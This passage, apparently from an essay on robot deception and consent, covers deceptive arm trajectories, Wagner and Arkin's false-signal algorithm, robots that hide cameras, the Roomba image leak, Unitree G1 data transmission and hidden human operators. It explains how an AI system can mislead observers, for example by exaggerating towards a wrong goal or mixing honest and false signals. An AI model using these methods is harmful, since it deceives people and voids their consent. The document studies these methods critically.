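- S is the arm's starting position and Q is its current one.
- C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far. The researchers calculated cost by adding up the squared speed over the whole movement.
- V(Q→G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from the current position to the goal, and V(S→G) is the lowest possible cost from the start.
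- exp is the exponential function, and Z scales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The quantity in square brackets is therefore the effort the robot will have wasted if G is its goal. Suppose the two bottles seemed equally likely to be the goal at first, and the path so far wastes 1 unit of effort if the arm is going left but 3 units if it is going right. The observer should now think the left bottle is about 88% likely to be the goal.

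To deceive, the robot chooses the path that gives the smallest value of:

∫ P(actual goal | path up to time t) dt

Throughout its movement, the robot makes its real goal look as unlikely as possible. When there are only two possible goals, this means making the wrong one look as likely as possible. The software starts with the direct path and gradually bends it while avoiding obstacles. Calculating the path took less than a second for a robot arm with seven joints.

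An indirect path is not deceptive in itself. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that shares control with a person and may first move slightly off the direct path to make its true goal clear. In a physical experiment, this reduced users' effort by 27%, because they could see that the robot had understood them and so let it take over sooner.

### What the movements made people believe

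Dragan and colleagues first asked six volunteers to draw deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. In 67% of cases, the volunteers exaggerated a movement towards the wrong goal. Less often, they switched between the two goals or kept the path ambiguous until the end.

The researchers then tested such paths on people recruited online, who watched part of a movement and guessed where the robot was going. Among 234 viewers, the deceptive paths misled significantly more people than a straight path did, except near the end of the software-generated path, when 65% of viewers identified the real goal. In a comparison with 313 viewers, exaggeration misled people most, followed by ambiguity and then switching. Even so, many who saw the ambiguous path were confident that the robot was "clearly" heading for one goal when it was moving straight down the middle, so a robot can evidently give people a firm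 false belief without pointing them towards it.

The results were similar when 120 people watched a real robot arm reach for one of two bottles. Some viewers reasoned much as the model predicts, commenting that the first movement would be inefficient if the robot were reaching for the other bottle. When the arm finally turned towards its real target, some dismissed the turn as an adjustment of the hand.

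These viewers had nothing at stake, but 12 others played a game against the robot in person. They had to identify the bottle it was reaching for and grab it first. After two practice rounds in which the arm moved directly, it made a deceptive movement. Seven players thought the robot had deceived them intentionally. Of the other five, two attributed the deception to a programmer and three thought the arm had to move that way, for instance because it needed to stretch. On average, players rated the robot as a better adversary afterwards but trusted it less. One player's trust did not fall, because the robot had broken no rules.

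These players agreed to a contest of anticipation, and for a moment they falsely believed that the arm was going for the other bottle. The researchers caused that belief, whether or not the players blamed the robot. Knowing the arm's real target would have changed which bottle a player grabbed, but probably not whether they wanted to play, so their consent to the game seems valid.

The same movement could be much more serious in a hospital. Suppose an arm seems to be reaching for a cup beside a patient's hand, and she keeps still to let it pass. If it then takes her wrist to measure her pulse, she has permitted it to reach for the cup but not to touch her. On Tilton and Ichikawa's account, the touch would presumably lack her permission even if she would have agreed to the measurement if asked.

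If a goal counts as an inner state, an exaggerated path combines Danaher's superficial state deception and hidden state deception, because the path suggests a goal the arm lacks and conceals the one it has.

People can learn to distrust a misleading movement, but only if it misleads them consistently. In a final study, 51 people each watched six movements, guessed the goal of each one and then saw the real goal. Exaggerating the movement towards the wrong goal fooled everyone the first time but was much less effective by the sixth. The most successful strategy was to exaggerate towards the wrong goal at first and then choose at random between misleading and honest movements. A robot may therefore mislead people more effectively if its signals are often accurate than if they are always false.

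### How a false signal changes a choice

This model explains how a movement changes a person's belief, but consent also depends on what the person then decides. Four years earlier, Wagner and Arkin's *Acting Deceptively* had modelled how a false signal changes a decision. It used an outcome matrix, a table from game theory that lists what each party gains or loses under every combination of their actions.

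In their example, a robot hides from an enemy soldier in one of three corridors. The soldier gains 10 by searching the correct corridor and loses 10 by searching a wrong one, and the robot's gains and losses are the reverse. These outcomes make up the true matrix. If the robot hides on the left but leaves muddy tracks leading to the centre, the true matrix stays the same, but the soldier will picture a false one, the induced matrix, in which searching the centre wins.

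The robot chooses its signal by working backwards from what it wants the soldier to believe. It identifies the search that would harm it most and constructs a table in which that search looks worse to the soldier and the others look better. It then predicts how each available signal would change the soldier's beliefs and picks the one that would bring them closest to that table. In one calculation, the robot places false heat, sound and tracks on the right, which makes the soldier 93% confident that the robot is there. The soldier's expected gain from finding the robot is then 9.3 on the right and about 0.3 on the left.

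Wagner and Arkin tested this with robots playing hide-and-seek against each other. In simulation, the hider escaped in 78% of runs when it had no information about the seeker's sensors and in 95% when it had exact information about which ones the seeker had. It would escape a seeker choosing at random about 67% of the time.

They also ran 20 trials with small wheeled robots. The hiding robot drove towards one hiding place, tried to leave a false trail by knocking over coloured markers, and then went to another. It escaped 15 times, only slightly more than the 13 or so expected by chance. But it escaped in all 13 trials where it left the intended trail, and in only 2 of the 7 where it knocked over the wrong markers or none.

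These tests involved only robots deceiving other robots. The researchers had programmed the seeker to search wherever the markers indicated, so its mistakes are not evidence of how a person would respond.

Wagner and Arkin's software also determines that a situation "warrants" deception when the robot's outcome depends heavily on what the other party does and their interests conflict. These conditions identify when deception is likely to benefit the robot, but not when it is permissible. Many requests for permission could meet them. For example, a company that wants recordings from someone's home depends on that person's answer, and their interests may conflict.

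### From a false belief to an agreement

An example with invented numbers combines the two steps, from behaviour to belief and from belief to choice. A robot offers to help a visitor, who values the help at 10 but would lose 40 if the robot recorded them. If p is the probability that it is recording, the expected value of accepting is 10 − 40p, so the visitor should agree if they think recording is less than 25% likely.

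At first, the visitor thinks it is 40% likely, so they would refuse. Then the robot looks away. The visitor assumes that a recording robot would look away 10% of the time and a non-recording robot 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of recording is:

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.58 ≈ 7%

The visitor now agrees. But this robot always looks away, whether or not it is recording, so the movement carried no information. The visitor should still have thought recording was 40% likely and should have refused.

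| What the visitor knows or assumes | Probability of recording | Expected value of agreeing | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has not looked away yet | 40% | −6 | Refuse |
| It looked away, as non-recording robots usually do | About 7% | About +7.2 | Agree |
| It looked away, as it always does | 40% | −6 | Refuse |

A smaller mistake would also lead the visitor to agree. With these numbers, they only need to think that a robot is more than twice as likely to look away when it is not recording as when it is. That is a natural assumption for anyone who reads a robot's gaze as they would a person's.

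If the robot is recording, the visitor loses 30 overall and would have refused had they known the truth. If it is not recording, the case resembles that of Janet and the registered Republican. The visitor would have refused if they had learned only that the robot always looks away, but would have agreed if they had learned the whole truth. Even if the visitor happens to get what they wanted, the designer has given them a bad reason to agree.

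### Whether playing a game means agreeing to be misled

People sometimes enjoy misleading movements. Turkish ice cream sellers are known for offering a customer a cone and repeatedly whisking it away. In 2025, researchers programmed a robot arm with five tricks based on this routine and recruited 91 people to take an ice cream-shaped object from it. Each person experienced one straightforward handover and one deceptive handover with a short, medium or long series of tricks. Because of an equipment failure, the researchers analysed results from only 90 people.

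Participants found the deceptive handover more pleasurable, engaging and challenging, and thought the robot slightly more competent. But they rated the robot as less reliable, transparent, benevolent and ethical, and felt less safe. The effect sizes were 0.45 for the increase in pleasure and 0.50 for the drop in perceived safety, on a measure where 0.14 counts as large. The length of the routine did not significantly affect these ratings. People who took the cone did not feel significantly safer than those who failed to, which suggests that the robot's unpredictability bothered them more than losing did.

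A person can enjoy a trick without having agreed to it. Similarly, on Bromwich and Millum's account, approving of a lie afterwards does not make the earlier consent valid. A better argument for consent is that misleading the other player can be part of a game. *I shall feint* (Holt, 2026) draws on the philosopher Kathleen Pearson's distinction between strategic deception, such as a feint, and definitional deception, such as secretly taking steroids. Only the feint is part of the game. On this view, someone who knowingly plays against a feinting robot has agreed to be misled about its next move.

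That agreement has limits, though philosophers disagree about where they are. *Deception in Sports* (2014) argues, against Pearson, that even some deception between competitors is morally unacceptable. An experiment by Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel in *Scammed By Robots* suggests that the deceiver's role matters too. In it, 48 people gambled for chocolate coins by trying to find the ace among three cards. One lamp-like robot was the dealer and played against them, while another advised them by indicating a card. For half the participants, the adviser was right nine times and then wrong in a final double-or-nothing round, so they lost their winnings. The two robots then turned to each other and celebrated.

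Of the 24 people who received the false tip, 16 said in interviews that the adviser had worked with the dealer to deceive them, and several spoke of betrayal. The 24 also expressed more negative attitudes to robots in general than people who received only correct tips. Some of that difference may reflect the loss itself, since the other group never lost anything by following the adviser. Still, the interviews suggest that people who expect an opponent to mislead them don't necessarily expect it from a partner, even in the same game.

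Joining a recognised game can therefore amount to agreeing to be misled, but only by the parties and in the ways the player could reasonably expect. Someone who knows the Turkish ice cream routine and steps up for a turn has probably agreed to have the cone pulled away. A customer who has never heard of it has agreed only to receive an ice cream, and may think the robot is broken. Even a willing player has not agreed to every risk of standing next to an unpredictable arm, or to being filmed by a hidden camera.

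## A household robot that conceals what it records

*Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), an essay about privacy and home robots, gives the example of a robot that averts its eyes while another camera keeps recording. Suppose a woman is about to undress in her bedroom when her robot comes in to collect the laundry. She glances at it, it looks away, and she undresses while the other camera records her.

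She drops her guard because a person who looks away can no longer see her. But Berzuk and colleagues point out that a robot can observe people through cameras elsewhere on its body even when its eyes are closed. According to Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger, whose work Danaher discusses, humanlike features make people automatically expect a robot to behave as a person would. She may therefore relax before she has thought about where its cameras are, even if she knows that it is a machine with no sense of modesty.

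The robot's eyes may be working cameras that really have turned away, so the gesture misleads her only about the hidden camera. Even if she tested the eyes thoroughly, she would not discover the hidden one.

She has agreed to have the robot in her home, to let it fetch the laundry, and presumably to let it see where it is going, but she has not agreed to let it film her undressing. On Tilton and Ichikawa's account, her permission for the robot to be there can be valid without covering the recording.

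The robot looked away long after she bought it, so the gesture cannot have influenced the purchase. It influenced a smaller decision, whether to let the robot stay in the room for the next few minutes. Kaminski and colleagues call such problems "boundary management" and distinguish them from problems with data and relationships. If she would have sent the robot out had she known about the camera, the recording was a deal-breaker for that decision, even if she would have bought the robot anyway.

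Because the robot looked away, the manufacturer would have a weaker defence if it argued that its terms of sale mentioned continuous recording. The disclosure requirement also forbids misrepresentation, and the gesture contradicts the terms at the moment when she most needs to know whether the robot is recording. Kaminski and colleagues propose five design principles. One of them, "honest anthropomorphism", would presumably mean here that a robot should look away only when all its cameras have stopped recording. The others are to collect as little data as possible, specify what it is for, limit its use, and give people continuing feedback and a say.

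### Danaher's argument that hidden recording is betrayal

Danaher thinks hidden state deception can deserve stricter rules than other deception. He starts from the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a sale under a contract, and thick relations, such as friendship and family. Shared history and a sense of belonging hold thick relations together, and the people in them owe each other loyalty. For Margalit, betrayal typically involves a third party, as when a husband has an affair, and gives the betrayed person good reason to reconsider what the relation meant.

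Danaher then argues that people can have thick relations with robots. Companies market some robots as companions and carers, and a robot that shares someone's daily life can build a history with them. If it secretly records that person for a company, it exploits the relation it helped to create. The company cannot excuse this by saying the robot owes its loyalty to its maker, because the maker is an outsider to the relation.

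Danaher accepts, as a rule of thumb, that a hidden recording may be permissible if it serves a greater good. A government trying to prevent a terrorist attack might be able to make that case, while a company collecting marketing data would struggle to. If the recording counts as betrayal, it is harder to justify, because a greater good does not so easily override the duty of loyalty in a thick relation.

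This argument is more convincing about blame than about consent. If the robot in the bedroom had been delivered that morning, the woman would have had no history with it, but the filming would still have been without her consent. Danaher himself accepts that some robots, such as one that makes coffee in a café, may never have more than thin relations with people. Betrayal can explain why a hidden camera hurts more after years of companionship and why a company that encouraged the attachment deserves more blame, but it does not explain why consent was missing.

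The argument also relies on Danaher's controversial view that consistent outward behaviour can be enough to make a robot a genuine friend. People who reject that view could still use another option he mentions, fiduciary duties, such as the loyalty a lawyer owes a client whether or not they are friends. He notes that these duties currently cover few professional relationships and would need to be extended to robots. They have a clear advantage for protecting consent, because a manufacturer could owe them from the first day, however the user felt about the robot.

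Danaher's definition of deception also requires an ulterior end, but the woman would be just as mistaken about being filmed if nobody had planned to mislead her. Purpose matters more for consent because it is often part of what people agree to. Someone may accept a camera that helps a robot avoid furniture but refuse the same camera if the company studies the pictures for marketing. A good purpose can sometimes justify recording a person without permission, but it does not mean the person gave permission.

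### What the Roomba testers agreed to

In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 robot vacuum took pictures inside people's homes. iRobot sent images to Scale AI, which hires contractors around the world to label data for training AI. Workers in Venezuela then shared some of the images in private groups on Facebook and Discord, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022), which summarised an investigation by MIT Technology Review. At least 15 images leaked, including shots of a child and of a woman on the toilet.

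Nearly a dozen people who took part in iRobot's data collection between 2019 and 2022 then contacted the magazine. Its follow-up article, MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), examined the agreements testers had signed. The main agreement was about 1,300 words.

| What happened to the images | What iRobot had told testers |
|---|---|
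| The vacuum cleaner recorded them at home | It disclosed this in the agreement, and one tester also described a prominent sticker on the device |
| iRobot used them for machine learning | It disclosed this in the agreement |
| Outside companies received them | It mentioned vetted vendors bound by strict confidentiality |
| Human workers viewed and labelled them | It did not mention this explicitly in the agreements the magazine saw |
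| Some US testers' data went abroad | It mentioned foreign processing only to testers based outside the US |
| Workers posted some of them online | It had promised confidentiality |

iRobot replied that the images came from paid data collectors and employees, not customers, and that each had a corresponding consent agreement. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, defended the collection of such data as necessary for training the robots. A spokesperson said that tests involving labelled images had additional, specific terms, and that the people who had come forward might not have taken part in the work behind the leak. iRobot would not show the magazine the agreements for the 15 images, so it is unclear whether the people in them knew that workers would label their pictures. The company ended its contract with Scale AI.

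Judging by the agreements, the main problem was that iRobot left out information about the people who would look at the images. Nobody hid the camera. Describing the work as "machine learning" may have added to the misunderstanding, since a reader could easily assume that only a computer would see the images.

Not all the testers made this mistake. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, understood that someone would tag the videos and thought iRobot had handled the disclosure responsibly. Greg, a software engineer who estimates he has tested over 50 products, expected some human review but not nearly so much. Another tester assumed the recordings were only for checking problems internally. A fourth had skimmed the terms and missed the part about sharing images with a third party, which the tester said "would've given me pause".

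Igor's consent to the recording and labelling looks valid. The tester who expected only internal checks may not have consented to the labelling, if knowing about it would have led them to refuse. The tester who skimmed the terms has a weaker complaint about disclosure, because iRobot had mentioned outside vendors, and someone who would have paused might still have agreed. All of them were speaking after the leak, when people can easily overestimate how firmly they would have refused.

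The leak is much simpler to explain, because testers who agreed to confidential use of their images for product development did not agree to let workers post them on Facebook. This is true whether or not the testers held a false belief when they signed. Even Igor objected that a contractor had been able to export the data.

Greg had trusted iRobot, and he called its failure to protect testers "a violation of trust", even though the robot was a vacuum cleaner rather than a companion. His reaction suggests that people can feel betrayed over a robot without having a close relationship with it, which is another reason to place the duty of loyalty on the manufacturer.

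This kind of betrayal can happen even when the device is secure. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* reports that an independent firm tested the security of another model, the Roomba i3, in 2022 and found no issues. Such a test can show whether outsiders can break into a robot, but not what happens to images after the company collects them.

### What the Unitree G1 sends to its maker

The Unitree G1 is a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes how the security company Alias Robotics took one apart, analysed its software and monitored its network traffic. It concludes that the robot was sending audio, visual, spatial and movement data to external servers without notifying users or getting their explicit consent. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks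 to China* adds that transmission began within seconds of switching the robot on.

It is less clear how much of this data would reveal what people near the robot said or did. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, published by CIIRC CTU, an institute of the Czech Technical University, says examples of the transmitted data contain battery status, motor positions, motion-sensor readings and details of running software. It describes the microphone, camera and laser-scanner data as streams available on the robot, which does not establish that they were transmitted. Help Net Security, however, reports that the captured samples show the robot sending audio. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* says only that the transmissions potentially include audio, visual and spatial data.

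There is therefore stronger evidence that the tested G1 contacted outside servers than that it sent them everything it saw and heard. Even so, CIIRC CTU warns that motor and movement data collected for long enough can reveal a building's layout and people's routines. The institute also notes that nobody has independently replicated the findings at scale across the robot's software versions.

Unitree disputes the findings and says it does not collect private or sensitive data without authorisation, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*. The article, which covers the robot's appearance at a 2026 electronics fair, cites no independent audit that has settled the matter. Unitree's answer also doesn't make clear what it counts as authorisation, and a clear choice during setup would be very different from a line in a long document.

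If Alias Robotics is right, the G1 resembles the robot with a microphone that nobody mentions. Its owner can object to not being told, but not necessarily to being deceived. Deception would be a fair complaint if a gesture, a light or a statement made the owner believe that the data stays at home. Unitree's denial is such a statement, and if it is false, it would mislead anyone who relied on it when buying a G1.

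Telling owners about the transmissions would not be enough if they had no reasonable way to refuse. CIIRC CTU reports that researchers who tried to turn off the transmissions found encrypted settings and processes that restarted automatically. Keeping the robot offline would prevent leaks but also disable some of its functions, and unauthorised modification voids the warranty. Berzuk and colleagues raise a similar concern about "take it or leave it" contracts, especially when a family feels it needs the robot. An owner who discovers the transmissions after paying for a G1 is even less able to refuse.

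Security flaws are a separate problem because they may let someone watch an owner without the manufacturer intending it. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that Unitree's Go1 robot dogs came with an apparent backdoor that let anyone spy on customers. Humanoid.guide describes flaws in the G1, disclosed by the researcher Olivier Laflamme in August 2026, that allowed an attacker to take control of its system. An owner has not agreed to a stranger's access, but a manufacturer that doesn't know about a flaw has not deceived anyone about it.

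That excuse no longer holds once someone reports the flaw. After researchers published a different attack on its robots, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE RAS that the company had ignored earlier warnings. On Bromwich and Millum's account, if a company knows about a flaw and has reason to think it would deter buyers, it cannot rely on the consent of customers it has misled about the robot's security.

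### Owners cannot consent for their guests

A home robot will often record people who never signed a consent agreement. iRobot responded to this problem by encouraging its data collectors to remove anything sensitive, including children, from the spaces where the robot worked. Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy advocate interviewed by MIT Technology Review, objected that this arrangement leaves one person to affirm the consent of everyone in the home. Keeping children out of the recordings also isn't easy, because both they and the robot move around.

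An owner can decide whether a robot may enter the house, but not whether it may film an adult guest in the bathroom. The owner can't give proxy consent for the guest, because proxy consent is for people who cannot decide for themselves. A parent may be able to give it for their own young child, but that doesn't cover the child's visiting friends.

Visitors therefore have to give their own permission, which they can do without signing anything. A guest who reads a clear notice that a robot is recording in the living room and chooses to sit there may have given permission by staying. But a guest who sees an ordinary-looking vacuum cleaner may not know it has a camera. Staying is also much weaker evidence of permission when leaving is difficult, as it is for a home carer or a cleaner who needs the work.

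Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, consider social robots a greater privacy and security threat than traditional smart home devices because they collect a lot of data, have humanlike features and can interact with their surroundings. Guests can avoid a fixed camera by staying out of the room it is in, but a robot may follow them elsewhere.

### How people judge a secret recording

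In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested how people react to a case where a guest doesn't know about the recording. They recruited 507 people online and analysed answers from 498 of them. Each participant read one of three short stories, each written to represent one of Danaher's three kinds of deception.

In the hidden state story, Alex stays in a rented holiday home after reading about robberies in the area. A robot housekeeper cleans the house and shows no sign that it can do anything else. Alex doesn't know that it records video as it works, including while Alex is there.

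In the external state story, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks when her husband will be home. Her robot assistant knows that he died about three years ago but tells her he will be back soon. In the superficial state story, a robot helps a shop worker called Anita carry a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow, though it cannot feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to take over.

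Participants rated their approval of the robot's behaviour from −100 to +100 and its deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether it was deceptive. The published counts for the three stories add up to 496.

| Story | Respondents | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret recording | 161 | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 (73%) |
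| Lie about Maria's husband | 169 | +22.7 | 62.4 | 93 (55%) |
| Pretended soreness | 166 | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 (55%) |

People disapproved of the secret recording most and found it the most deceptive. They found the other two robots about equally deceptive, but on average approved of the lie to Maria and disapproved of the pretended soreness. Differences between the stories accounted for about 35% of the variation in approval but only 6% of the variation in how deceptive people found the robots, so whether people accept a robot's behaviour depends on more than how deceptive they think it is. The researchers had expected more people to be unsure about the pretended soreness, since philosophers disagree about such displays, but found no significant difference.

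People judged the housekeeper robot most harshly, even though Alex had no history with it. This counts against the view that prior trust explains what is wrong with hidden recording. It does not refute Danaher, who claims only that betrayal adds a special wrong in some relationships.

When the researchers asked participants to justify what the robot did, 38 people who read about Alex gave a common justification. Of these, 23 mentioned robberies or safety and 15 suggested that the video was for checking the robot's cleaning. Another 58 said nothing could justify it. For the lie to Maria, 98 people gave a common justification, either preventing harm or sparing her feelings, and 10 said there was none. For the pretended soreness, 45 gave a common justification, nearly always that the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers, and 38 said nothing could justify it.

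The hidden recording was the only case in which most people accused somebody besides the robot of deception. Of the 161 respondents, 111 named the owner or manager of the house, 16 named the robot's programmer or creator, and 2 named someone else. Only 32 thought nobody else had deceived Alex, while 132 of those who read about Maria and 123 of those who read about Anita blamed nobody but the robot. Some readers accused Anita or her co-workers of deception.

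Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently to a real robot than to a written story. They also used only one story for each kind of deception, and the stories differ in other ways. For instance, the lie to Maria spares her distress, while the recording has no obvious benefit for Alex. People might have been much more forgiving if the robot had secretly recorded Maria to detect falls. When asked which behaviour they had been judging, only 97 of the 161 people who read about Alex clearly identified the recording.

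The housekeeping robot doesn't look away to suggest that it isn't recording. It looks like a machine that only cleans, and the owner doesn't mention the camera. Most respondents still called this deceptive, so the distinction between a false signal and silence may matter less to the public than to philosophers. Perhaps respondents felt that presenting the robot as a housekeeper was itself a false signal.

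The study measured approval and perceived deceptiveness, but not whether participants thought Alex had consented to anything. These judgments can differ, as Sommers found when people condemned a liar but still thought the deceived person had consented. Alex had agreed to rent the house, and probably to share it with a cleaning robot, but no one had asked Alex for permission to film.

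## A robot that a hidden person controls

In remote operation, a person elsewhere controls a robot's speech or movement, usually while watching or listening live. A hidden camera, by contrast, may record for months without anyone watching the footage. A user who doesn't know about the operator may confide in a stranger while believing that only a machine is present.

Researchers often conceal operators on purpose. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, named after the man behind the curtain in the story, people interact with a machine they believe works by itself while a person controls some or all of it. Researchers usually do this for practical reasons. In the *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling* experiment, a robot told young children a story while an operator followed what the children said, because software could not do so reliably. Language models have since made operators much less necessary for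 conversation, but robots still need human help with many physical tasks.

Hiding the operator can require a cover story. In *Getting acquainted*, the researchers had only one room at a school, so they seated the operator behind each child and introduced the operator as a student observer. In *The effect of conversation on altruism*, the researchers told participants that an AI living in the year 2220 controlled the robot, but a staff member controlled it from another room.

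### Two mistakes about the operator

A user who doesn't know about the operator may wrongly think that no one is listening, or that the robot is more capable than it is. The children in *Getting acquainted* could make only the second mistake, because they knew that an adult was within earshot but not that the adult was choosing the robot's replies.

People's belief that nobody is listening affects what they disclose. *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots* (Kory Westlund and Breazeal, 2015) discusses children who told secrets to robots during research. If an operator is listening, an adult hears a secret that the child did not choose to tell them. Not knowing about the operator also affects what people permit, since someone may let a machine into the bathroom but not a stranger.

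Overestimating a robot mainly affects how much people rely on it. Suppose a man lets a robot manage his medicines because it has answered all his questions sensibly. If a nurse typed those answers but software manages the medicines, he has learned almost nothing from his experience of the robot about whether his pills are safe. In Danaher's terms, the operator makes two kinds of deception possible at once. The robot conceals its ability to relay a conversation to a person, and it appears to have a conversational ability that it lacks.

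People who learn that a person controls a robot will not always refuse it. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, adults who heard that a person was controlling a robot were more willing to call it friendly, sensitive and caring than those who heard that it was autonomous. The researchers suggest that these participants may have been describing the operator. Someone who is afraid of falling at home may also be glad to learn that a human is operating the robot. Since some people would object to an operator and others would welcome one, the supplier cannot know how someone will react without asking.

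### An on-screen pet with a stranger behind it

*Ethical Issues Raised by the Introduction of Artificial Companions to Older Adults* (Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) examines a commercial companion for people with cognitive impairment, a cartoon dog or cat on a tablet that cost around $400 a month. A technician in Latin America or the Philippines watches and listens through the tablet and types replies, which the pet speaks aloud. Typing hides the technician's accent. Technicians work around the clock and read a summary of recent events before each shift, so the user always seems to be talking to the same animal.

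The device is not a robot, and Portacolone and colleagues caution that this limits what their analysis shows about robots. But it is a clear example of the hidden-operator problem. They note that health professionals also remotely guide Zora, another artificial companion.

Portacolone and colleagues identify three ways in which the pet can deceive its users. First, users may never have been told that a human technician guides the pet, or may have forgotten or not understood. Second, the pet tells users "I love you", although a machine has no feelings and the technician typing the words is a stranger to them. A technician may grow fond of a user, but the company also trains technicians to foster intimacy, and the user cannot know whose affection the pet is expressing. Third, users may believe the pet is real, though Portacolone and colleagues doubt how many do, and suggest that some may knowingly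 blur the distinction between a real pet and an artificial one.

The company partly disclosed how the pet worked. The pet was supposed to introduce itself with "I am an avatar powered by a team of professionals", and a sticker listed "GPS tracking and audio video streaming for monitoring". Both statements were true, but a user could think the "professionals" were the engineers who built the pet, and nothing on the sticker indicated that the person watching also spoke for the pet. When Portacolone asked the developer about this at a public seminar, he replied, "It's slightly on purpose that the disclosure is slightly vague." He let caregivers decide how much to explain.

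One care provider said that staff demonstrated the pet, asked whether the person was comfortable with it, and mentioned briefly that somebody was there to talk to at any time. They did not dwell on the constant watching, because "that'll make an anxious person more anxious". The provider also wondered whether it matters to a person with cognitive impairment if they are talking to a human or a computer.

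Her own explanation suggests it does matter to some of them. If staff play down a fact because it would upset people, they have reason to think it could change whether those people agree. On Bromwich and Millum's account, this makes it hard for the provider or the company to rely on the resulting consent. The person agreed to a talking pet, and perhaps to having help on call, but may not have agreed to let a series of strangers watch them at home.

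Like the household robot that averts its eyes, the pet's sleep mode gives a false impression of privacy. A user who wants to be left alone can put the pet to sleep and will see it sleeping, but the system can still turn on its sensors from time to time to check on them.

The service can still be useful. The provider's organisation found that the pet reminded people of appointments, helped with telephone calls about bills and answered questions at night that would otherwise have gone to their children. Technicians can also notice a fall or a negligent home aide. One man complained that the pet was "like a nagging wife" but chose to keep it. However, the evidence is thin because Portacolone and colleagues relied on interviews with two providers, the seminar and media coverage, and did not interview users.

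The paper's most detailed example of a user comes from a Wired article about a widower who had worked with computers. He named his on-screen dog Pony, stroked its paws on the glass and was delighted when it said that it loved him. His daughter worried that she was tricking him, but reportedly neither she nor the developer told him about the technicians. He might have been just as delighted had he known about them, but without that information he could not decide whether he minded.

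#### Consent that the user forgets

Someone in the early stages of dementia can understand that a person controls the robot, agree to this and later forget it. Portacolone and colleagues point to research practice, where investigators regularly remind participants with cognitive impairment that they are in a study, and involve a surrogate or stop when a participant can no longer understand this. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* (Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues, 2024), a review of 25 publications on robotic coaching for older adults, similarly recommends renewing consent and repeating information about the technology.

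Consent can remain valid after a person forgets giving it. A surgeon may operate on a patient under anaesthetic, for example, even though the patient doesn't remember agreeing to the surgery. But the user of a companion robot keeps making new decisions, such as whether to mention a bank account or a quarrel with a daughter. A user who has forgotten that a person controls the robot makes each of these decisions under a false belief, even if they once gave valid consent to having it at home.

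When a user can no longer decide, a relative may give proxy consent. The relative should then consider what the user would have wanted, which Portacolone and colleagues call "substituted judgment", and not just their own peace of mind. Portacolone and colleagues add that a person's preferences may change with the illness, so what the user would have wanted when healthy may not settle the matter.

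### How people expect to feel about being misled

A survey by Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), reported in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, gives relatives some idea of what people would want. In June 2020, the researchers emailed 2,434 members of an online research group in the United States, and 1,082 responded. The analysis covers 825 people aged 25 to 88, with an average age of 64. They saw pictures of two companion robots, imagined having dementia, and rated how comfortable they would be with their main support person "letting you believe that an artificial companion is a real human".

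| Response | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 35.7% | 48.9% | 43.6% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 28.0% | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 24.5% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Very comfortable | 11.8% | 6.9% | 8.8% |

About 69% were therefore uncomfortable and 31% comfortable. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, women were less comfortable than men, and people highly confident with computers were more comfortable than others. The quarter of respondents who reported memory problems did not differ significantly from the rest. In response to another question, 68.7% thought that a talking companion would not make them feel less lonely.

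The survey's respondents imagined mistaking a machine for a human, while users of the on-screen pet may mistake a human for a machine or an animal. People who dislike being fooled would probably object to both. But people who fear losing human contact might object only to the machine that passes for a human, because the pet's users do talk to a human, even if they don't know it. The written comments suggest another reason to object to a hidden operator. Their most common theme was privacy and excessive monitoring, which came up in 45 of the 315 comments.

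People also find it hard to predict how they would feel if they had dementia. Sixteen people commented that they would have no opinion or would not care by then, and others said it would depend on how ill they were. The survey did not include people living with dementia, and about 95% of respondents were white. Its most useful lesson for families is that opinions differ enough to make guessing a person's wishes risky. A relative who asks while the person can still answer will have a much better basis for proxy consent than a survey average.

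### What children understand about the operator

Children raise a different difficulty, because explaining how a robot works may not change how they treat it. In MIT Media Lab's *Making new (robot) friends*, Jacqueline Kory Westlund, then a doctoral student, recalls an early trial. In 2013, she hid in the kitchenette of a Boston preschool and voiced Mox, a small fluffy robot, as 17 children took turns telling it about their favourite animals. Her team then explained how the robot worked and showed the children the remote controls, and they all tried out its facial expressions.

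One boy then asked if he could teach the robot to make a paper airplane. Kory Westlund asked whether he wanted to teach her, since she had been controlling it. He said no, he wanted to teach the robot.

He may not have understood the explanation, or he may have understood it and still preferred to play with the character, as a child might rather talk to a puppet than to the puppeteer. His request is consistent with both possibilities, and Kory Westlund considers each. For his assent, it matters more whether he realised that anything he told Mox would reach her. He had little reason to suspect this before the demonstration.

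In *Transparency, teleoperation, and children's understanding of social robots* (2016), Kory Westlund and Breazeal proposed a more systematic test. They planned to tell some children about the operator before they met a robot and others only afterwards. They would then compare the children's behaviour, learning and emotions, and see whether the effects depended on age. The paper reports no results.

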